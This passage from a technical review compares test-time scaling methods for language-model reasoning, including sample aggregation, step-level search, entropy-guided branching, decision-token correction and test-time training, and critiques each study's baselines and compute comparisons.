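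The quality of the first samples matters more than the quality of the combining. Maheswaran and colleagues split the work on AIME 2025 between a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and a weaker version without long reasoning. Accuracy was 88% when the reasoning version wrote the first samples and the weaker one combined them, but only 65% with the roles reversed.

### Models trained to combine samples

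Ordinary models aren't specifically trained to combine solutions, so such training might make them better at it. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the Sample Set Aggregator, to read a set of samples and return a final answer. With five samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the 3-billion-parameter aggregator averaged 56.1% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for voting. Coverage was 59.7%.

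Qi and colleagues checked where the correct answers came from. On each benchmark, at least 87% of them were copies of an answer in the samples:

| Benchmark | Correct, copied from a sample | Correct, not in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7% | 5.5% |
| MATH | 75.6% | 3.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0% |
| Olympiad problems | 34.9% | 4.9% |

The percentages are shares of all problems. Even the last column overstates the number of new solutions. Qi and colleagues read these cases and found that most of the samples contained the right answer, but in a format that the answer extraction missed. The GSM8K figures show the same problem. By the count behind the table, 9.8% of the problems had no correct sample, but the reported coverage of 95.5% implies only 4.5%.

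The Sample Set Aggregator isn't a strong test of whether combining samples can produce new solutions, because it was prompted to identify a correct answer among the samples. During training, it also learned to write very little reasoning of its own.

#### AggLM

AggLM had more freedom to write a new solution. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their prompt told it that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. They trained on every set of eight samples in which the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many easier sets. Training on only the hard sets, or on all the sets, gave much smaller gains.

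| Source of the eight samples | Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Untrained model combines | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | HMMT 2024 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |

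AggLM beat the vote in all twelve combinations of samples and benchmark that Zhao and colleagues tested, but it exceeded coverage in only one, by less than one point (the last row of the table). AggLM reasons at length before answering, while the model that wrote those samples had its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, a single fresh attempt by the untrained model scores 22.5% on HMMT 2024, so AggLM could have beaten the samples' coverage by solving some problems itself.

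Zhao and colleagues show one case in which AggLM was right although all eight samples were wrong. The task was to write the area of a region as a√b and give a + b. The samples' answers included 15, 28 and 508, while AggLM calculated an area of 507√3 and returned 510. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often AggLM succeeds overall when every sample is wrong.

### When every sample is wrong

Three other studies count such cases directly, each with four samples per set:

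| Study | Model that combines | Test | Right when all four samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Refine* (2025) | A 7-billion-parameter model trained to refine samples | Several mathematics benchmarks | 5.9% |
| Maheswaran and colleagues | Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 0% |
| Maheswaran and colleagues | GPT-OSS | HMMT 2025 | 3–9% |
| Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME and HMMT 2025 | 15.5% |

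Models that combine samples can therefore succeed when selection must fail. But a model might also have solved the problem without seeing any samples. Farmanfarmaian tested this by having the same model solve each problem again from scratch, with the same settings and token limit:

| Correct samples among the four | Combining | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
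| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four samples were wrong, the model was less likely to succeed if it was shown them than if it made a fresh attempt. The difference is barely statistically significant and depends on about 20 problems where the two methods had different accuracies. Fresh attempts took a median of 56 seconds, compared with 14 for combining, because the model wrote nearly five times as many tokens.

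The 27.7% figure shows that many of these solutions were missing only from those four samples. Farmanfarmaian built the sets deliberately, and 55 of the 60 problems contributed at least one set with no correct sample, including problems that the model often solves. In ordinary sampling, all four samples are wrong 81% of the time on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, but only 6% of the time on one that it solves half the time. Ordinary sampling therefore produces sets without a correct sample mostly on hard problems, where a fresh attempt is also less likely to succeed.

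#### Why wrong samples can do harm

The model often repeated wrong answers from the samples. When all four samples were wrong and the model's combined answer was also wrong, it matched one of theirs 85% of the time on AIME and 89% on HMMT. When the model made fresh attempts without seeing the samples, its wrong answers matched one of theirs 37% of the time on AIME and 51% on HMMT. In a separate test, Farmanfarmaian replaced the samples' final answers with other wrong values and left the reasoning unchanged. This made the model 6.8 percentage points more likely to return those values.

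Copying may not be the whole explanation, because a long prompt full of irrelevant work may be enough to make the model do worse. When Farmanfarmaian showed the model solutions to unrelated problems instead, its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than on a fresh attempt.

The same model can combine partial results when the task clearly calls for it. Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, with each number in a different wrong sample. The model succeeded 76.7% of the time when combining the samples, but never when it made a fresh attempt or saw only the samples' final answers. So the low success rate on competition problems doesn't mean the model can't combine two pieces of information. In real samples, the correct steps aren't marked, and the key step may be missing from all of them.

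#### One correct sample among several

Combining most clearly beats voting when exactly one of the four samples is correct. In such cases, the refiner in *Learning to Refine* found the right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. Farmanfarmaian's rate of 67.2% is also high enough for a lone correct solution to spread under RSA, since 4 × 0.67 is about 2.7, which is above 1. However, the advantage of that rate over a fresh attempt was not statistically significant.

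When two or more samples were correct, voting scored higher than combining, though the difference could be due to chance, and voting needed no further model calls. A user doesn't know how many samples are correct, so they can't use these results directly to decide when to combine. But the results suggest that combining adds little when most samples already agree, which is when Squeeze Evolve skips it.

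Farmanfarmaian tested one small model on two competitions, using a single round of combining and samples cut off at their first answer. Models that combine complete solutions over several rounds could behave differently.

### Comparing coverage at equal numbers of attempts

To show that repeated combining reaches solutions that ordinary sampling misses, an experiment must compare its results with the coverage of an equal number of separate samples, as with self-revision. For RSA's usual settings, that means 160 separate samples, not only the first 16.

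Rance, Pizzati and colleagues made this comparison with 60 attempts per problem in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026). They ran RSA with 12 solutions for five rounds, and also tested Self-Refine and Reasoning Cache, the method that passes on summaries. They counted a problem as solved if a correct answer appeared at any stage. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, these methods did not consistently solve more problems than separate sampling.

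The methods often stopped exploring early. Rance and colleagues use "attractor" to mean a set of similar answers that a method rarely leaves. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 54% of runs reached an attractor within the first four rounds. For RSA alone, the figure was between 61% and 89%. Staying in an attractor can be useful if its answers are correct. But among pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors, 15% had one attractor with only wrong answers and another with at least one correct answer.

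Rance and colleagues switched models between steps, choosing each step's model at random from GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. Coverage was 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of separate samples from that mixture. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, since the weaker models wrote two thirds of the separate samples. But the researchers report similar results against other baselines, including higher temperatures and sampling at equal cost.

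This result is better evidence that combining samples finds solutions best-of-N sampling misses than a correct answer produced from four wrong samples, because the baseline had as many chances to find them. It supports combining answers from different models more than it supports combining one model's own samples. Some of the additional answers could also be lucky guesses.

The mixture had higher coverage than GPT-OSS-120B alone but lower final accuracy, because it was more likely to lose a correct solution. Rance and colleagues then gradually reduced the mixing over the rounds, which raised RSA's final accuracy to 2.2 points above that of GPT-OSS-120B alone on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 points above it on the Reasoning Gym games.

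With an exact checker, one should check every solution from every round, because later rounds can lose correct solutions found earlier. Without a checker, one should compare the method with voting that uses the same amount of compute. That comparison should also include a vote over the first-round samples alone, and fresh attempts on the problems where no first-round sample was correct.

### Reports and other long tasks

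Combining samples has a different advantage when there is no single right answer. In a research report, one sample may have the best sources and another the clearest analysis, so choosing one loses the strengths of the other. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares a system that writes a new answer from several attempts with a version that picks the best attempt. Writing a new answer did much better on research tasks. The difference was smaller on search tasks, where an attempt is usually either right or wrong.

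## Guiding or training the model during the attempt

Best-of-N sampling evaluates only finished attempts. A system can also intervene earlier, by rejecting a bad step, replacing a single token or retraining the model between attempts. Each of these changes the distribution of attempts, so a solution that almost never appears in ordinary samples can become common. The success rate of any selection rule still cannot exceed N times p, but p is now the success rate of the guided process.

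### What a check after each step can save

Suppose a solution needs five particular steps, and the model takes each with probability 0.1. A complete chain succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 attempts. If a perfectly reliable check follows each step, the model can retry that step until it passes, which takes ten attempts per step and 50 for the whole solution on average. For a 95% chance of finishing, 90 step attempts are enough, whereas ordinary sampling needs about 300,000 complete chains.

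The saving comes from keeping partial progress. When an ordinary chain takes four right steps and then a wrong one, it fails, and the next chain starts over. Keeping progress helps much less if all the difficulty lies in one step. A step with a probability of 1 in 100,000 still takes about 100,000 tries, though each try is shorter than a complete chain.

Real checks make mistakes. The formula for the share of accepted samples that are correct applies to steps too, and if one wrong step ruins the chain, raising that share to the fifth power gives the chance of success. For a few invented checks:

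| Check | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accepted steps that are right | Chains that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | All |
| Good | 90% | 5% | 67% | 13% |
| Weak | 90% | 50% | 17% | 1 in 7,776 |
| Misleading | 20% | 60% | 4% | 1 in 17 million |

The good check is far more useful during the attempt than at the end. If it were applied only to finished chains, and accepted correct and wrong ones at the same two rates, only about one in 5,600 accepted chains would be correct. The misleading check steers every chain away from the solution, which makes success about 170 times less likely than with no check.

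A step check that can guide a search is also hard to build, because it has to predict whether the chain can still succeed from the current step. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines before it, but not that the line brings the proof any closer to the theorem.

### Step-by-step search with a verifier

The usual procedure, beam search, works like this:

1. From each partial solution, have the model write several candidate next steps.
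2. Score every extended solution with a verifier, such as a reward model trained to grade steps.
3. Keep the few with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the chains reach an answer, then choose among the finished chains as in best-of-N sampling.

Keeping several partial solutions partly protects the search from a bad score. If the search keeps only one, every later step builds on any step that was misjudged. A depth-first search follows the most promising branch and returns to an earlier step when the scores drop.

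Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared a depth-first search with voting on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The search method was Tree of Thoughts, in which the model scores its own intermediate steps. The table shows average accuracy, with the number of generated tokens per question in brackets:

| Model | One chain | Tree of Thoughts | Vote over four samples |
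|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600) | 35.8% (15,500) | 42.6% (24,400) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000) | 54.5% (14,900) | 53.4% (21,800) |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600) | 62.7% (16,300) | 63.1% (21,800) |

With the smallest model, the search used more than twice as many tokens as a single chain and gained nothing, as one would expect if the model scores good and bad steps almost the same. The larger models gained one to three points.

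Voting and the search did not use equal compute in this comparison. Voting generated about 50% more tokens than the search, but the count leaves out the tokens the model processed to score steps. The search's token count would allow only two or three samples for voting, and a vote over two is no more accurate than a single sample. With equal budgets, the search could therefore have done better than voting with the 7-billion-parameter model, and perhaps with the largest.

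On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the search scored 82.4% with QwQ-32B, against 76.5% for the vote. But the search used 19,700 tokens per problem and the vote only 6,800. A single chain used 6,600, so the vote probably relied on one program rather than four. The right baseline would have been to generate four programs and choose among them in a sensible way.

### Redirecting a chain where the model is uncertain

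Scoring every step takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to intervene only where chains tend to go wrong. They divided the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid ones; people checked some of its labels. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the chain. After an error, the model usually continued with reasoning consistent with it, so wrong chains were much longer than correct ones.

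The paragraph where an error began also tended to have high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. When Zhu and colleagues returned to the last valid paragraph and sampled new continuations, at least one reached the right answer for just over 20% of the failed chains. (Fresh chains from the beginning might have rescued some of those problems too.)

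Their method, GUARD, uses entropy to decide when to branch:

1. At the start of each paragraph, compare the entropy of the next token with all the entropies so far.
2. If it is in the top 10%, write three continuations of 200 tokens each. One is the model's ordinary continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:".
3. Keep the continuation with the lowest average entropy and carry on from there.
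4. In the last fifth of the token budget, stop branching. If the model is about to write "Wait", end the reasoning and make it answer.

GUARD averaged 45.0%, 59.8% and 71.3% with the three models in the table, using about 7,000 tokens per question. It scored 2 to 8 points higher than the vote over four samples and used about a third of the tokens.

Much of this gain may come from step 4. Every chain had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and on the 2024 AIME a single chain from the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 8,400, so many chains probably ran out before reaching an answer. When Zhu and colleagues turned off the late-stage control, that model's average fell from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above a single ordinary chain. A fairer baseline would be a vote in which each sample also has to answer before it reaches the limit, which is just as easy to do. The settings for the vote are also unclear,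 because Zhu and colleagues give a temperature of zero for their experiments, at which four samples would be nearly identical.

But the token limit can't explain all of GUARD's gains, because GUARD also helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model whose answers seldom reach the limit. With GUARD, the model averaged 26.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.1% for a vote over four samples.

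#### More reliable, or able to solve more?

These accuracy figures don't show whether GUARD finds solutions that are missing from ordinary samples or just finds the usual ones more often. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, tested this for a similar method. It also waits for a jump in entropy, but it then adjusts the model's internal state instead of branching. In a few steps of optimisation, it finds a small vector δ that minimises

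(1 − λ) × (misfit to the text so far) + λ × (entropy of the next token)

and adds it to the internal state before the model chooses that token. The first term keeps the correction consistent with what the model has already written, the second makes the choice more decisive, and λ sets the balance. The method then discards the vector.

On the 2024 AIME, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 49.3% to 61.3%, averaged over five runs. In a timing test with another model, the method took 17% longer than ordinary generation. Voting also worked better over corrected samples than over ordinary ones. But as Mu and colleagues drew more samples, coverage converged to that of ordinary sampling. The corrections made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which helps a single attempt or a vote but adds little for someone with an exact checker and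 a large N.

### Correcting a few decision tokens

A stronger model can supply choices that the original model would rarely make. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had Qwen3-0.6B-Base write solutions and let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model take over for one token at a time. At each position, they computed the next-token probabilities of both models, p_small and p_large, and measured the disagreement between them with the cross-entropy

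−Σ p_small(y) log p_large(y)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The value is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one considers improbable. If it exceeds both a fixed threshold and a multiple of the recent average, the large model chooses the token and the small model continues from there.

The results, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Source of the tokens | Accuracy of one sample | Coverage with eight samples |
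|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25% from the large model, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Large model writes the opening, 25% of its usual length | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| 4% from the large model, at the greatest disagreements | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| 13% from the large model, at the greatest disagreements | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Large model only | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing a few tokens at well-chosen positions helped more than replacing six times as many at random positions. The models disagreed most often near the beginning, and many of the replacements were words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "first", "but", "wait" or "check". In one example, the small model misread a question about football scores. The large model inserted a few words that started a second reading of the sentence, and the small model did most of the arithmetic correctly.

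With 13% of the tokens replaced, 152 of the 400 problems went from no correct sample in eight to at least one, and 3 went from at least one to none. Eight failures on a problem are weak evidence that the small model can't solve it, but the 2025 AIME results are stronger evidence. The small model got none of its 240 samples right, so its average success rate on those problems was probably below about 1%. With the replacements, 27% of the samples were correct, and 17 of the 30 problems had at least one correct sample.

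These solutions depend on knowledge from the larger model. The large model alone covers more problems than the combination and would take less compute, because the method runs both models at every token. Shen and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to diagnose where small models fail. Anyone claiming that it beats best-of-N sampling should use samples from the large model as the baseline.

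Jumps in the small model's entropy can be used to find where it needs the large model's help. In a version that used less compute, the large model took over at these jumps, which made up about 8% of the tokens. Accuracy reached 65.8% and coverage reached 87.2%, almost the same coverage as the large model alone.

The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. On 50 GPQA questions, the corrections raised coverage from 78% to 88%, compared with 78% for the large model. But eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time.

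### A detectable error that the model can't repair

A model's internal state may contain information about errors that doesn't appear in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict from that state whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. In a smaller test, predicting from the state after only the first step gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only that step's text.

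That looks like a good signal for guiding a search. Yuan and colleagues tried to use it in four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the "error direction" from the internal state while the model was writing. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and fell by 6 for the 3-billion-parameter one.
- **Selection.** With 12 samples per problem, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model and 70% for the larger. A majority vote gave 75% for both, and coverage was 88% and 91%.
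- **Retrying.** Having the model revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the answers that were actually wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Patching.** They blended the internal state from a correct chain into a new attempt at the same problem. With equal parts of each, the smaller model's accuracy dropped from 65% to zero, because the output became incoherent.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates how well the computation is going but does not itself improve it. The selection result also has a simpler explanation, which is that much of the 0.95 may come from recognising hard problems, and this does not help in choosing among attempts at the same problem. On 18 problems where the smaller model produced both correct and wrong samples, the wrong ones scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a wrong sample outscores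 a correct one only about 65% of the time (an AUROC of 0.65). Step-by-step search also needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones within a single problem, since it chooses among continuations of that problem.

None of the four tests used the signal to choose among continuations partway through a chain, as GUARD does with entropy, so they don't rule out that use. Steering might also work better with a more specific aim than avoiding errors. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Fang, Wang and colleagues decompose the model's internal state into 65,536 features, only 50 of them active at a time. They then look for features that produce a particular strategy, such as rereading the problem or backtracking. Strengthening such a feature made the next part of the chain show the intended strategy more clearly in 76% of tests on AIME problems,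 as judged by a panel of three language models. Fang and colleagues report that redirecting wrong chains in this way raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This is an advantage over sampling only if it exceeds the gain from an equal number of unsteered continuations.

### Building on earlier attempts

Some tasks have a graded score instead of a right answer. For example, one program may run in 5 milliseconds and another in 2, or one mathematical construction may prove a tighter bound than another. For these tasks, the best attempt so far is a natural starting point for the next.

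Evolutionary search stores the model's attempts with their scores, puts some of the better ones into the prompt, and asks the model to improve or combine them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. An outside program measures each attempt, whereas in recursive aggregation the model normally has to judge the earlier solutions itself. The program serves the same purpose as the step check in the five-step calculation, because each measured improvement stays available for later attempts.

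Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and also train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each round starts from eight earlier solutions. To choose them, the method gives every stored solution s the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

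Q(s) is the best result that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher. The count n(s) is how often the method has already built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. The second term makes the method more likely to try promising solutions that it has rarely built on.

After each round, training makes the better attempts more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, but here only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with reward R by

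e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting solution)

With β = 3, an attempt with a reward of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a reward of 1. The method adjusts β during training because a large value makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no extra weight to the tiny improvements near the end.

#### Against 25,600 separate samples

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with the best of 25,600 separate samples from the same model. On some tasks they also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts. The arrows show whether lower or higher scores are better.

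| Task | Best human result | OpenEvolve | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program on an H100, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| The same task on an A100 ↓ | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.50973 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9015 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
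| AtCoder contest, fishing net ↑ | 566,997 | – | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest, production planning ↑ | 847.7 million | – | 772.4 million | 848.4 million |
| Removing noise from cell data ↑ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-N sampling on every task. The gap was largest on the GPU program, a kernel for a matrix operation used in protein-structure prediction. The best kernel among the baseline's 25,600 samples took nearly five times as long to run as TTT-Discover's, so better selection could not have closed the gap. On another kernel task, TTT-Discover again beat best-of-N easily but did not beat the best human entry.

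Plain sampling did surprisingly well on Erdős's problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known upper bound on the constant involved from 0.380927, a human result, to 0.380924. The best of 25,600 separate samples lowered it to 0.380906, an improvement on the human result about seven times as large. AlphaEvolve used older models (Gemini 2.0), so this doesn't show that evolutionary search is useless, but a new record set by an elaborate method doesn't prove that the method was necessary.

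One likely reason is that each attempt at this problem was a program that could run for ten minutes, and most of these programs contained an optimisation algorithm, so much of the search took place inside a single sample. With the same model, OpenEvolve did worse than plain sampling on this problem but better on the other three where both ran. Its prompts grew so long that many of its attempts ran out of space, so it might do better with a larger limit.

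#### Reuse and training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also separated the effect of building on earlier solutions from that of training. These are the fastest H100 kernels from one run of each version, in microseconds on their own test system:

| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for a high average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
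| Training that favours the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reuse alone accounts for most of the improvement. Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch, and ordinary training added little even with reuse. Only reuse combined with the special training objective beat the best human kernel (1,371). Each version was run only once, so small differences may be noise, but the gaps between about 5,300, 2,000 and 1,200 are probably too large to be noise.

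The comparison matches the number of attempts. It leaves out the cost of training and of reading earlier solutions, though the total was only about $500 per problem.

### When training does worse than sampling

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) reports the opposite result, also with gpt-oss-120b on GPU kernels. The tasks come from KernelBench, and an attempt succeeds if the kernel is correct and faster than a reference version. Barnes first trained the model on 80 KernelBench tasks, then compared two ways of using 320 attempts on five new ones. Best-of-N sampling made 64 separate attempts per task, while test-time training used the attempts to update the model.

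The headline comparison uses two different measures. Best-of-N scored 100% on the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, while training scored 30.6% on the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Without training, 39.8% of individual attempts succeeded, so the trained model did 9.2 percentage points worse. The trained result is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 11.3, so this deficit could be due to chance.

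On five harder tasks, the separate samples scored 36.9%, while the model scored 16.3% after one training step. However, the training run started at 17.5%, before any update. Since 17.5% and 36.9% are both scores for the same untrained model, something other than training must explain most of the gap between 36.9% and 16.3%.

Barnes has some direct evidence that further training can do harm. In one run, the success rate rose to 42.5% after two updates and fell to 36.3% after the third. Further training also made the model assign higher probability to slower kernels in a fixed set of samples. Barnes calls this over-sharpening, meaning that the model concentrates on the mediocre solutions that happened to succeed early and loses the variety that produces the best ones.

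The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in several ways:

| | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 25,600 | 64 |
| Updates | 50 | 1 to 5 |
| Builds on earlier solutions | Yes | No |
| Training objective | Favours the best attempts | High average reward |
| Goal | The fastest possible kernel | Any kernel faster than the reference |

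Barnes tested roughly the version that also failed in TTT-Discover, where ordinary training without reuse reached 5,329 microseconds and plain sampling reached 5,352. The goal also matters, because when about 40% of attempts already succeed, a handful of samples is enough and training can add almost nothing. Barnes attributes the difference to the sparse rewards in TTT-Discover's problems, but TTT-Discover's kernel task also gives every correct attempt a graded score.

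The title of Barnes's paper refers to a rule for choosing among the correct kernels for a task. The rule picks the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability, on the theory that expert code is rarer in the training data than ordinary code. This choice beat the reference in 80% of cases, against 50% for the most probable correct kernel, but there were only ten cases, from five tasks, and the difference is not statistically significant. On a larger set of 19 tasks, the rule did better on 9. A user who can time all the correct kernels doesn't need the rule.

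### Tasks without a graded score

Answers to most reasoning problems are either right or wrong, with no partial credit. If all 512 attempts in a round are wrong, each gets a reward of zero and the same weight, so training has no direction in which to move the model. There is also no reason to build on one wrong attempt instead of another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that their method currently works only with continuous rewards.

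On programming problems, the number of tests a program passes can serve as a rough grade, although a program that passes nine out of ten tests may use an approach that can never pass the tenth. On problems without a checker, a method called TTRL rewards attempts that agree with the majority vote. On problem B from the first section, where the most common answer was wrong, this training would make the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

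AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also avoided this difficulty. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it generated easier problems related to the one it had to solve and trained on those. A model can solve some of these even when every attempt at the original fails, so they provide the successes that training needs.
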